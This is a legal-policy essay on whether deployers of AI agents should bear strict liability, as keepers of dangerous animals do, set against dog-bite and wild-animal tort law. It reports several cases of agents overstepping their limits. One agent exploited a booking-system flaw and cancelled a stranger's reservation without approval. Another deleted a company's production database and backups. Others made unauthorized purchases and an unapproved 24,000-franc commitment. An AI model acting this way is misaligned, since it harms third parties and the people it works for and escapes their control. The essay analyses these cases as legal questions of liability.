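# Should deployers of AI agents be strictly liable for unforeseen harms, as keepers of dangerous animals are?

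## The question and the terms it turns on

Under tort law, people who injure others may have to compensate them, even if no contract requires it. Judges have long applied this law to harm done by animals, which have keepers but act on their own. AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal through many actions with little human direction, and it can do damage that nobody told it to do. Some lawyers would make whoever puts an agent to work pay for that damage however careful they were, as the keeper of a tiger must. Others would make people pay only if they were careless, or only if they already knew the agent was dangerous. The choice also matters before anyone is hurt, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent before release and to contain it, that is, to put technical limits on what it can reach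 or change. How strong that reason is under each rule is disputed.

### A dog and a booking agent

On December 8, 2018, the postal carrier Rebecca Flanders brought a package to a house in New York State. When Stephen Goodfellow opened the door, the family's 70-pound dog slipped past him and bit Flanders in the shoulder. The injury took several surgeries to repair. Goodfellow testified that the dog had never growled or shown its teeth in his presence and that he had received no complaints about it. The facts set out in the New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025) include no earlier bite. But two other postal workers swore that the dog used to snarl and slam into the window glass as though trying to get at them.

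The agent belonged to an Australian man whom press reports call Andrew, who had asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. The case became public in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. It then discovered that the system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from a waitlist to move Andrew up. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved this step and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). Accounts differ on how far Andrew prompted the removal. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the security researcher Florian Roth stressed that Andrew had asked whether the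 agent could put him first, which the system had no legitimate way to do. But the original news report places the first cancellation before he asked.

Losing a place on a gym waitlist is hardly worth a lawsuit, but suppose, for comparison, that it cost the stranger real money. Who would have to pay for the loss?

### Three rules

Under negligence, a person is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Flanders would have to prove, for example, that a careful owner would have shut the dog in another room before opening the door. The gym customer would have to prove that a careful person in Andrew's position would not have let an agent alter bookings on a live system without approving each change. If Goodfellow and Andrew took reasonable care, the victims bear their own losses.

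The one-bite rule, which is older, comes from the common law (law that judges developed case by case). It makes the keeper of a domestic animal strictly liable only if the victim shows scienter, the keeper's knowledge that this particular animal has a dangerous tendency. Despite the name, a growl or a snap can be enough to put a keeper on notice, and in New York a keeper who should have known of the tendency is treated like one who did. Flanders's claim therefore depended on whether the Goodfellows had seen or heard what the postal workers described. The trial court dismissed the claim because nothing showed that the couple had been at home at the time. The Court of Appeals thought a jury could find otherwise and sent the case back without deciding who must pay. Applied to the gym, the rule would make Andrew pay only if he knew, or should have known, that his agent was apt to exploit flaws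 in other people's systems. The bookings made months too early seem to be a similar warning, provided that he noticed them and understood how the agent had obtained them.

Under this rule, a keeper is not strictly liable if the animal had shown no sign of being dangerous. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2015), an 82-year-old farmer had petted his neighbor's new ram for weeks before it knocked him down and battered him for as long as half an hour. He spent 16 days in hospital. The neighbor was a friend, and the farmer refused to accuse him of negligence, so he sued on strict liability alone. He lost because the ram had never shown any sign of viciousness.

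Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused even if one took reasonable care. Washington imposes it for dogs, though not for rams, through a dog-bite statute, which makes a dog's owner or keeper liable for a bite without proof of scienter or negligence. The statute covers victims who were in a public place or lawfully on private property, such as a carrier delivering a package. Had the Goodfellows lived in Washington, they would owe Flanders damages whatever they knew and however firmly they had held the door, unless a defense applied. Nolo's *The "One-Bite" Rule for Dogs* notes that owners keep some defenses even in strict-liability states. The counterpart for AI is keeper-style strict liability, which falls on whoever controls an agent when it causes harm. Under that rule, Andrew would have to pay for the stranger's loss however he had worded his request and however good his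 intentions were.

These rules can operate side by side. From 2006 until the Flanders decision, New York allowed only the scienter claim against the owner of a domestic animal, with a few exceptions. A victim may now sue on scienter, negligence or both. The New York Court of Appeals made the change partly because, it wrote, liability that depends on knowledge gives owners "little reason to familiarize themselves" with whatever in an animal's character might lead it to do harm. The opinion contains no data on whether owners behave this way. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a company liable only for dangers it knew about would gain by not looking too closely at what its agent might do.

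The comparison between AI and animals is at least a decade old. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, imagined a pet wolf that kills a neighbor's chickens. The wolf's owner has to pay even if the wolf had always been tame, whereas a Chihuahua's owner might not have to unless the dog had shown signs of violence. He suggested that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like the wolf, and systems with a proven safety record like the Chihuahua. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, goes further and favors strict liability, with an escaped tiger as her example. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she describes this as one of three camps, alongside product liability and negligence, and admits that it is not popular at present. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan instead offers a qualified defense of negligence as the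 main rule for companies that develop the large general-purpose models on which agents run. Whichever rule would work better, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), considers judges unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

### What an agent does, and who controls it

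Ordinary software carries out instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares it to a vending machine that dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from examples, and an agent acts on them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts agents with chatbots. When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference breaks the goal into subgoals, picks tools such as a web browser or a payment form, checks the results, revises its plan and may complete the purchase without further human input. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. The user chooses the goal but often none of the steps. Some of the steps can be perverse, as with the robot vacuum cleaner in Herbosch's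 account that ejects dust in order to collect it again. Safeguards against unwanted steps sometimes fail. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without authorization, despite a built-in check meant to stop purchases without the user's permission.

Several parties have a hand in such an event, and the useful way to tell them apart is by what each of them controls.

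- The developer is the organisation that trains the model. It controls the training data, the training itself, the tests before release and the decision to release.
- The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work. It controls which accounts, files and tools the agent can use, which actions need a human's approval, and whether anyone watches. Most containment is therefore in its hands.
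- The user gives the agent a task, and controls the wording of the request and little else.

One person can fill two of these roles. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, identifies the components in the gym case as Anthropic's Claude model and an agent platform called OpenClaw. Anthropic was thus the developer, while Andrew, who ran the agent for himself, was both deployer and user. In business, the deployer and user are usually different parties. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot (a simpler system than an agent) gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares. The airline was the deployer and the passenger was the user, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, defines the roles similarly. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for personal or commercial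 purposes or for a third party, and a developer can also be a deployer.

Other companies can stand between these parties. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* names Anthropic as the maker of the model, Cursor as the agent product that ran it, and Railway as the cloud provider whose system allowed the same command to wipe the backups. PocketOS was both the deployer and the first victim, and the outage also affected its customers.

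### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Everyone in this debate talks about unforeseen harm, and they do not always mean the same thing. The word can refer to

1. harm that this defendant did not foresee, although others did or a simple check would have revealed it;
2. harm that nobody in the industry had foreseen at the time, although more research or testing could have uncovered it;
3. harm that nobody could have foreseen by any available method.

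The Goodfellows' defense belongs under the first heading. They said they knew nothing of the dog's aggression, though two postal workers had seen it through the glass. A deployer is in the same position if it never reads the developer's published test results, or never tries the agent on a copy of its own systems before giving it access to the real ones. Such a deployer may escape liability under the one-bite rule, unless the warning signs were so plain that it should have known. It would be liable for negligence if a reasonable deployer would have checked. Under strict liability, it would be liable regardless of what it knew or should have known.

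The rules also differ in another way when the whole industry has missed a harm. No one has scienter. A negligence claim is hard to win, because the victim has to show that reasonable care called for a precaution no competitor was taking, and Calo's interviewer at Axios adds that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim claiming failure to warn would have to prove either that the developer knew of the risk or that it should have foreseen it in light of "then-existing scientific and technical knowledge". Strict liability in its pure form has no such limit, so the company pays for harms its whole field overlooked and has a reason to fund the research that would find them.

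If no method could have revealed a harm, the prospect of paying damages cannot lead a company to test for it. That prospect could still lead the company to deploy fewer agents or to restrict all of them as a precaution. Even strict liability may not cover such harm. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) observes that strict liability claims, like those in negligence and product liability, require some proof of foreseeability. The choice of rule therefore affects testing most under the first two meanings.

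Which meaning fits a case depends heavily on how one describes the harm. Nobody predicted that an agent would remove a particular stranger from a gym waitlist through an unguarded cancellation function, but ASD had already identified the risk of agents taking shortcuts and exploiting loopholes in its guidance on adopting them. Herbosch thinks that much legal writing exaggerates AI's unpredictability, because the type of output that existing systems produce is generally foreseeable even when the particular output is not. Yao accepts that foreseeability at this general level can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but doubts that it helps a court divide the blame among developer, deployer and user. The gap between negligence and strict liability is smaller if courts describe harms broadly rather than narrowly, because negligence will then cover many harms that companies call unforeseen.

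### The parts of the question

Whether deployers of AI agents should be strictly liable, as keepers of dangerous animals are, depends first on whether the reasons for holding a wolf's owner strictly liable also apply to software that millions of people use. The evidence on this point consists of court decisions, the Restatements (summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute) and the arguments of scholars who apply them to AI.

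If the comparison holds, someone has to be the keeper. In animal law, the keeper is whoever possesses or controls the animal, not necessarily its owner or breeder. Andrew possessed his agent in some sense, but Anthropic had trained the model and he could not have retrained it. Legal argument matters here too, as do records of AI incidents, which show who could have prevented what.

Legal texts cannot settle which liability rule rewards testing and containment, because that is a question about behavior. Economic theory predicts behavior under stated assumptions, and experiments and field studies from other areas of liability show whether people and firms respond as predicted. Bite statistics are the closest evidence to the animal comparison itself, because many US states have replaced the one-bite rule with dog-bite statutes and researchers can look for a change in injuries. Some governments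 have instead forbidden or restricted keeping dogs of listed breeds or types, and studies of these breed bans bear on whether it works to regulate by category rather than by the individual animal's record. But an owner with one pet differs greatly from a company running thousands of copies of the same agent, so applying any of the dog evidence to such a company requires further argument.

A defendant is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets or insurance to pay for the harm it may cause, and threatening to make it pay more than it has may not change its behavior. Andrew could probably afford a gym class, but a start-up whose agent disables a hospital's records could not pay for the consequences. The AI LEAD Act covers the reverse situation, in which the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach and the deployer has to stand in for it. Evidence on ability to pay comes from present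 law and pending bills, the insurance that companies can buy for their agents, and the size of the losses in incidents so far.

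## How animal law assigns liability

The one-bite rule covers only domestic animals. Under the common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable from the day they take it in. Most US states have since passed dog-bite statutes, although several of those labeled "strict liability" still keep part of the one-bite rule.

### Wild animals

Section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the current American statement of the rule, makes an owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*). An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A captive butterfly is undomesticated but harmless, so § 22 does not apply to its owner.

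*Collins v. Otto*, a 1962 Colorado decision in H2O's online casebook *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, shows how little room this leaves for a defense. The Ottos had kept a coyote for about two years, on a collar and a 15-foot chain, and warned local children to stay away from it unless one of the couple was there. The coyote had recently had pups, and Mr. Otto gave one to a four-year-old visitor to pet while the mother coyote was nearby. She attacked the boy while the couple were indoors, and his scars required at least two operations. The Ottos argued that they had not known the coyote was vicious and that the child had been careless, and a jury found in their favor. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed. The law conclusively presumes that anyone who keeps such an animal knows it is dangerous, so the jury should have decided only the amount of damages.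 Some form of scienter remains under this rule, but courts attribute it to the keeper because of the species, whatever the keeper knew about the individual animal.

A wild animal's record of good behavior does not protect its keeper from liability either. *Franken v. City of Sioux Center* (1978), an Iowa case in the same casebook, concerned a tiger that a city had bought for its planned zoo. The mayor, the city manager and various children had petted the tiger safely before it bit a man's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court applied the rule that a keeper may reasonably believe a wild animal is tame but still "takes the risk that at any moment the animal may revert". If courts treated AI agents as wild animals, a deployer could not avoid liability by pointing to months of uneventful testing.

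Lawyers can disagree about which animals are wild. In *Abrevaya v. Palace Theatre*, a 1960 New York trial court case, a monkey riding a greyhound in a stage act leapt off and attacked a girl in the audience. Her lawyers asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that every monkey is a wild animal. They cited a treatise that listed monkeys with lions and tigers, while the theater cited a legal encyclopedia that listed them with bees and deer, as animals that can be tamed. The judge sent the question to trial and remarked that an expert in zoology would be more help than either book.

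### Domestic animals and the one-bite rule

For all other animals the starting point is § 23 of the same Restatement. It makes an owner or possessor strictly liable on three conditions:

1. the animal has dangerous tendencies that are abnormal for its category;
2. the owner or possessor knows of them or has reason to know;
3. the harm results from that dangerous tendency.

The comparison with the animal's own category excludes some very dangerous animals from strict liability. Bulls, stallions and rams injure people more readily than cows, mares and ewes do, but courts have regarded their temper as normal. The Washington Court of Appeals gave the traditional reasons when it rejected the claim of the farmer battered by his neighbor's ram: farmers have long kept such males for breeding, and their dangerous temper is closely tied to their usefulness. A comment to § 23 suggests that courts might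 in future hold owners of unusually dangerous breeds or sexes strictly liable without proof that they knew or had reason to know that the particular animal was dangerous. The Washington court declined to follow this suggestion. If most AI agents exploit loopholes, that habit could similarly count as normal for their category and fall outside § 23.

Courts usually call the tendency in question "vicious". Favre (2004), in *Detailed Discussion of Dog Bite Laws*, considers the word misleading because liability depends on how likely the animal is to hurt someone, not on its state of mind. The owner of a friendly Great Dane known to jump up on people can be strictly liable when it knocks somebody over. New York's definition is similarly broad and includes any behavior that reflects a tendency to put others at risk.

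The clearest proof that a keeper knew an animal was dangerous is an earlier injury of the same kind, but growling, snapping, baring teeth or lunging at visitors through a window may be enough. The earlier behavior must at least roughly match the harm. Favre notes that a horse's history of throwing riders does not show that it kicks, and that several courts have refused to treat fights with other dogs as a warning that a dog will attack people. The New York Court of Appeals took a broader view in the case of Rebecca Flanders, the postal carrier. It listed a scuffle between the Goodfellows' dog and another at the trainer's among the facts from which a jury could infer that the Goodfellows should have known of the danger. It also mentioned that the family let no strangers into the house and had not explained whether the dog was the reason.

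An owner can be liable for a dog's first bite. In *Borns ex rel. Gannon v. Voss* (2003), the Wyoming Supreme Court quoted the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that the saying that every dog gets one free bite "is not and never has been the law". An owner already has notice of the danger if the dog has tried and failed to bite somebody. One earlier bite is not always enough to establish notice. According to Favre, the test is whether the incident would have led a reasonably careful person to expect another injury.

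Victims often struggle to prove any of this, since they rarely know what the owner has seen at home. Two New York cases with similar evidence came out differently. In *Flanders*, both postal workers said that anyone in the house would have noticed the dog's behavior, and that was enough to send the question of the owners' knowledge to a jury. In *Scala v Lopez* (Molé, 2026), a trial-court decision, a dog that also weighed 70 pounds had dragged the nine-year-old holding its leash toward a passer-by and bitten her calf. A neighbor and a mail carrier described vicious barking, and the neighbor also described growling. The judge, Anthony Molé, excluded their statements because of defects in their form. He added that the statements would have made little difference, because neither witness said that they had told the owners about the dog's behavior or that the owners had been present to see it.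 He also wrote that barking at strangers and pulling on a leash are "normal canine behavior". The owners won without a trial. An owner who is out when the dog threatens callers, and who receives no complaints, is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who is at home and hears it.

### Negligence beside the one-bite rule

In *Borns*, the Wyoming court rejected the owners' argument that the one-bite rule, or scienter rule, protected them from every claim until they learned of a first bite. Their dog, Tramp, had bitten a child named Carmen in a camp. The owners allegedly knew that Tramp was unfriendly and that Carmen had repeatedly mistreated him, and did nothing when she did so again. The court said that the scienter rule "takes nothing away" from negligence and creates an additional liability for owners who know of a danger. Carmen could therefore win by proving that the owners had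 failed to control Tramp with reasonable care, even if they did not know of any tendency to bite, and even if he had none.

Negligence law requires more care as the danger increases. The Washington judges pointed out that the keeper of a bull must take greater precautions than the keeper of a cow, although neither is strictly liable without scienter. A keeper who fails to take reasonable care can therefore still be liable for many of the dangers that § 23 excludes from strict liability because they are normal for the category.

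As of 2015, some 36 states expressly allowed negligence claims for injuries by animals. New York did not, and its cases suggest why its restriction on such claims was hard to maintain. In 2013 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, made an exception for a driver who had hit a cow that wandered onto the road through a neglected fence. Two years later it refused to extend the exception to dogs. In 2020 it allowed a negligence claim against a veterinary clinic, reasoning that a business with expert knowledge of animal behavior did not need the protection of a notice requirement. Meanwhile, a lower court had rejected a claim by a pedestrian struck by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy street, and called its own conclusion "most unsatisfactory". The Court of Appeals abandoned the restriction in *Flanders*, citing this record as proof that the restriction was neither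 predictable nor fair.

The change may matter less than it first appeared. In *Scala*, the victim also argued that it was careless to let a nine-year-old walk such a large dog. Judge Molé dismissed this claim too, because the owners had not known that the dog was dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with *Flanders*, under which victims can prove either that the owner knew of the danger or that the owner failed to take due care. Molé's reasoning relies partly on decisions from before 2006, and a trial court's decision does not bind other judges. But if other judges follow his decision, New York victims without evidence that the owner knew the animal was dangerous will have gained little.

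### What the dog-bite statutes changed

*Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) counts 36 states with strict liability statutes for dog bites. Other counts are lower. An authority from 2003 or earlier, cited in *Borns*, found twenty. The count depends on how many conditions a statute can contain and still be called strict.

California has one of the purer versions, in section 3342 of its Civil Code. The law dates from 1931, and the state moved it into the Code in 1953, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Its elements are as follows:

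- *An owner.* Liability falls on the dog's owner. A person who merely looks after the dog is not mentioned, whereas Utah's statute applies to anyone "owning or keeping" one.
- *A dog.* Any dog will do, whatever its breed or history.
- *A bite.* A jogger whom a playful dog knocks over has to rely on negligence or scienter instead.
- *A lawful place.* The victim must have been in a public place or lawfully in a private one, which can be the owner's own property. Invited guests qualify, and so do people performing a legal duty, such as mail carriers.
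- *Damages.* The owner owes "the damages suffered", with no restriction to particular kinds of loss.

Under California's dog bite statute, the victim does not have to prove that the dog had been vicious before or that the owner knew it. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 463. Dog Bite Statute (Civ. Code, § 3342)* (2025), owners can be responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their dogs". The statute makes an exception for government agencies that use dogs in certain police and military work. Victims can also still bring the older claims that predate the statute, and the Judicial Council of California (2003) provides separate instructions for wild animals and for domestic animals whose owners knew or should have known of a danger.

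In *Priebe v. Nelson* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a dog's owner was not strictly liable under § 3342 to a kennel worker whose foot the dog had mauled. Nelson still owned the dog while it stayed at the kennel, and the statute's wording did not exclude kennel workers. The court reached this result because he had handed over all control of the dog. Only the kennel's staff, who were trained and paid for this work, could decide how to handle it and what precautions to take.

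Nelson could still be strictly liable under the common law if he knew or should have known that Mugsey was dangerous and failed to warn the kennel. Mugsey had bitten him and another dog owner about a year earlier, just after the two men had pulled their dogs apart. Priebe said that Nelson had not told her, and she was entitled to a new trial on the common-law claim. Under the statute, Nelson would have been liable to a stranger on the street whatever he knew about the dog, but once someone else had control of Mugsey, his liability depended on what he knew or should have known.

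Several states, including New Jersey and Washington, have nearly the same rule as California, and some, such as Massachusetts, also cover injuries other than bites. Others set stricter conditions for recovery or let the victim recover less. The table below, based on Wisch and Conley, compares five of these states with New York.

| State | When the statute applies | What remains of the older rules |
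|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A dog bites or attacks someone | The owner or keeper must pay medical costs only |
| Georgia | A vicious or dangerous animal is loose | The keeper must have been careless or have broken a law requiring restraint |
| Maryland | A dog injures or kills someone | Knowledge still matters, but the owner has to disprove it |
| Alabama | A dog injures someone lawfully present | Owners who prove they had no warning pay only the victim's actual expenses |
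| Tennessee | A dog is at large or out of control | Negligence applies on the owner's own property |
| New York | No dog-bite statute listed | The victim must prove scienter or negligence |

In Pennsylvania, Flanders could have made the Goodfellows pay for her surgery without proving what they knew. To recover for her pain, her scars or any lost wages, she would have needed another legal ground. Georgia's law differs from California's in a more basic way, because a victim has to show both that the animal was vicious or dangerous and that its keeper was at fault for letting it loose. A careful owner whose gentle dog suddenly bites a guest owes nothing under this law. Wisch and Conley describe Georgia's liability as "modified" but still include the state in their 36. Georgia's law does not meet the definition of a dog-bite statute used here, and anyone who compares bite rates between states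 with and without such laws has to decide how to classify the state.

New York is easy to misclassify. Favre's 2004 overview lists it among the states that impose strict liability regardless of the owner's knowledge. But under the rule described in the *Flanders* opinion, a claim for full damages depends on what the owner knew. There would have been little reason to appeal the case if the Goodfellows' knowledge had been irrelevant.

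England has also put its rules on animals into a statute, the Animals Act 1971, which keeps the distinction between dangerous and ordinary species. *Animals*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, lists four grounds of liability under the Act: dangerous animals, animals of a non-dangerous species, straying livestock, and dogs that kill or injure livestock. Victims can also sue for negligence, as in most of the United States, and English courts have accepted that a person can commit nuisance or battery by means of an animal.

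### Defenses and the limits of the risk

Strict liability removes the defense of having been careful, but other defenses remain. The most common one in dog-bite statutes is provocation, which generally means that the victim teased, hurt or tormented the dog. Arizona's test is whether a reasonable person would expect the victim's conduct to provoke a dog. Small children often provoke dogs without understanding the danger, so the law in Connecticut and Massachusetts presumes that a victim under seven did not tease or abuse the dog unless the owner proves otherwise.

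Trespass is the other standard exception. Some statutes exclude trespassers explicitly, and others protect only people who are lawfully present. Hawaii denies compensation to people who knowingly or intentionally enter the owner's premises unlawfully, while Ohio protects door-to-door sellers even if they lack a required permit. Florida gives owners more protection. An owner who prominently displays an easily readable sign with the words "Bad Dog" is not liable under the statute, except to children under six.

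A victim may also have accepted the danger. The man Stubby bit had put his hand into the cage although the tiger had been growling and, by some accounts, two people had told him not to. The Iowa court treated this kind of conduct, called assumption of risk, as a possible defense to strict liability, but held that a victim's ordinary carelessness was not a defense. Section 25 of the newer Restatement instead reduces careless victims' compensation in proportion to their share of responsibility, even when the defendant is strictly liable. Under that rule, Stubby's victim would still recover something if a jury found him partly to blame.

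Finally, the harm must come from what makes the animal dangerous. Section 23 explicitly requires this for domestic animals. For wild ones, the Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) requires that the injury result from a dangerous tendency characteristic of the species, or one that the possessor had reason to know about. Favre's example is a person who trips over a sleeping dog and is badly hurt. Even if the dog has bitten ten people, strict liability does not apply, because sleeping is not what made it dangerous. In a real case that Favre describes, a woman lost after claiming that barking dogs had frightened her into a street, where a car hit her.

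Because of this limit, a keeper is not strictly liable for every harm involving the animal. The limit also requires someone to describe the danger, which is simple for a tiger's claws but harder for an animal or machine that can do damage in many ways. Statutes that cover only bites avoid this difficulty because they specify the harm in advance. Other statutes are broader, such as Utah's, which covers any injury that a dog commits.

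### Why some lawmakers dropped scienter and others kept it

Legislatures made nearly all of these changes. By 2003, judges in only one state appeared to have abandoned the scienter requirement for dog bites without a statute. They did so in *Hossenlopp v. Cannon*, a 1985 South Carolina case in which a dog had injured a child. The court reasoned that either the dog's owner or the child's parents must bear the medical bills and other losses. Since everyone, including owners, knows that dogs tend to bite, it held that the owner should pay even for a first bite. Two of the five justices agreed that the child should win but objected to the new rule, one because he thought the legislature should decide the matter. The legislature passed a detailed strict-liability statute the next year.

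Priebe's lawyers offered a different justification for § 3342. They argued that anyone who chooses to own a dog creates a risk for everyone else and should pay for the resulting harm even without fault, which would have made Nelson liable. The California Supreme Court thought that this read too much into the statute. It described the statute's purpose as preventing dogs from becoming "a hazard to the community", so it looked for the person who could prevent the bite. Making Nelson pay made little sense on that view, because he was not there to control the dog.

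The New York judges kept scienter as a condition of strict liability and restored negligence as a separate ground for liability, stopping short of either position. Besides their concern that owners would have little reason to learn about their animals, they saw no good reason why a person who handles a car carelessly should have to compensate the victim while a person who handles a bull carelessly should not. This reasoning supports treating animal owners like everyone else, but it doesn't support a stricter rule for them.

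The usual argument for keeping scienter is also about fairness. As Favre explains it, owners should not have to pay for a danger they had no notice of, because notice gives them the opportunity to control it. The South Carolina court accepted what everybody knows about dogs in general as sufficient, whereas the traditional rule requires a warning about the particular dog. The same choice would arise with AI agents. General guidance that agents sometimes exploit loopholes could put every deployer on notice, or the law could require that a deployer's own agent had already misbehaved.

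Courts that keep the scienter requirement often add that victims can still sue for negligence. The Washington judges said this about rams, and the Wyoming judges said it about dogs when they refused to abolish scienter in *Borns*. But this remedy helps only victims who have a viable negligence claim. It was no use to the Washington farmer, who believed that his neighbor had not been careless, and it would be of little use to a victim in a court that followed *Scala*. The Wyoming judges acknowledged that some victims can prove neither negligence nor knowledge, and left them without compensation.

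The judges had two further reasons. A legislature could fit the rule to local conditions, for example by limiting it to towns, as Montana's does, which would spare the owners of Wyoming's many ranch dogs. The court also couldn't judge what a stricter rule would do, because it did not know how many dogs the state had, how many people those dogs bit each year or how badly, or whether owners could buy liability insurance and at what price.

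## Whether an AI agent is like an animal, and who its keeper is

Animals and AI agents both act on their own, and neither can be sued. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that modern AI systems act largely on their own but are not legal persons. Anyone harmed by an agent therefore has to find a person or company to hold responsible, as a dog-bite victim has to find the dog's keeper.

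Animals and AI agents can also both surprise the people in charge of them. A deployer whose agent has completed a thousand tasks without trouble has some reason to trust it, as did the Iowa officials who petted their city's tiger. But the deployer cannot learn much more by looking inside the agent. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a modern model is a vast array of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret.

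There is also an argument from fairness. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) connects the wild-animal rule with the legal theorist George Fletcher's idea of nonreciprocal risk. The owner of a bear exposes the neighbors to a danger they do not impose in return. Similarly, the stranger on the gym's waitlist had not sent an agent to tamper with Andrew's bookings. This argument would be weaker if nearly everyone ran agents, because people would then impose these risks on each other, as drivers do.

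### Where agents differ from animals

Lior nevertheless rejects the comparison with animals in this article, though she supports strict liability on other grounds. She doubts that anyone could sort AI systems into wild and domestic ones. People have trained every system for some task, so all are domesticated in a sense, yet even a system with an innocent purpose can behave unpredictably. Courts have had the same difficulty with monkeys, and a legislature could avoid it by listing the uses that count as dangerous. She also points out that animals have needs and purposes of their own, whereas people create AI systems to serve human purposes. It is not clear why this should matter to a victim. People have long bred dogs for human purposes too, and Andrew's agent did its damage while pursuing the goal he had given it.

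The way companies make and distribute agents raises harder problems for the comparison with animals. A dog breeder can choose a puppy's parents but cannot rewrite its character, whereas a developer trains a model on examples of good responses and writes principles for it to follow. In Ramakrishnan's view, this gives developers substantial, though imperfect, control over how their models behave. When an agent misbehaves, there is usually a company that might have prevented it, which is a reason to let victims sue the developer, whether or not the deployer must also pay.

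Copying complicates scienter. A dog's growl is a warning about that dog, but thousands of deployers may run copies of one model, and what one copy does is evidence about all the others. Suppose that a model takes a harmful shortcut once in every 10,000 tasks. A deployer that gives it 100 tasks has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing the shortcut, while a developer whose customers give it a million tasks can expect about 100 incidents. If courts applied the one-bite rule to each deployer's own copy, most deployers would lack scienter until that copy misbehaved, and the public could suffer thousands of first harms for which no deployer was strictly liable. If courts applied the rule to the model, one well-publicized incident might put every deployer on notice, and the rule would then soon amount to strict liability for that kind of harm.

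Neither approach is entirely satisfactory, because copies of the same model can behave differently. One may have a long memory of past sessions and access to a company's payment system, while another has neither. Ramakrishnan also sees no sensible way for a court to decide whether to judge an agent by the record of agents built on the same model, agents doing the same job, or whole systems, including the tools and software around the model. A court applying section 23 of the Restatement to agents would have to decide, since the section compares each animal with its category. A habit that every copy of a model shares is normal for that model but may be abnormal for agents in general.

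Developers can also update a model running on their own servers. An update may remove a dangerous tendency from every copy at once, which no breeder could do for a litter already sold. It may also make a deployer's experience with the model useless, as if someone had swapped a familiar dog for a lookalike overnight.

Finally, agents take instructions. *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) recounts how plaintiffs early in the twentieth century asked American courts to put cars in the same class as locomotives, dynamite and ferocious animals. The courts refused because a driver kept control of the car. The Georgia Court of Appeals wrote in 1907 that the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". An agent's user sets its goal, as a driver chooses a destination, but usually does not control each step. A person who orders an agent to break into a computer resembles one who sets a dog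 on a visitor, and ordinary law on intentional wrongs can deal with both. The animal comparison is most useful when an agent takes a harmful step that its user neither ordered nor ruled out.

Even in those cases, the victim may recover nothing under animal law. The Restatement's strict liability for wild animals covers physical harm, but much of the damage agents do is financial or digital. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes seemingly intelligent remarks about the markets. A listener who buys shares relying on those remarks and loses money has no claim against the trader, even if the trader could have foreseen the loss, because tort law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss. A statute that made keepers of AI agents strictly liable would have to specify which losses it covered. If it covered only physical harm, as the rule for wild animals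 does, the gym customer would probably recover nothing.

### Employees and products

Lior prefers to compare an AI system to an employee. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers hired and supervised them carefully. She argues that the other comparisons all lead back to the same three parties: a victim, an agent that cannot pay, and a person or company in control of it. Only the party in control can respond to the threat of liability, and it is also best placed to take precautions and buy insurance. Ramakrishnan opposes this approach but grants that it has the significant advantage of covering fraud and other wrongs that people normally commit on purpose, for which negligence law often provides no remedy.

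But an employer is liable only for what falls within the scope of the job. If an agent told to buy party supplies defrauds someone unconnected with the party, Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine to make the user pay. Yao would use this limit to divide responsibility, comparing an agent's unauthorized departures to an employee's "frolic", a detour for which the employer is not responsible. Courts would read the interaction log to find where the agent had left its assignment, and responsibility for what followed would shift toward the developer. That boundary can be hard to find. One user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao admits that ordinary language about the scope of authority could support either conclusion here, and would ask whether the agent had ever asked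 the user to approve the commitment.

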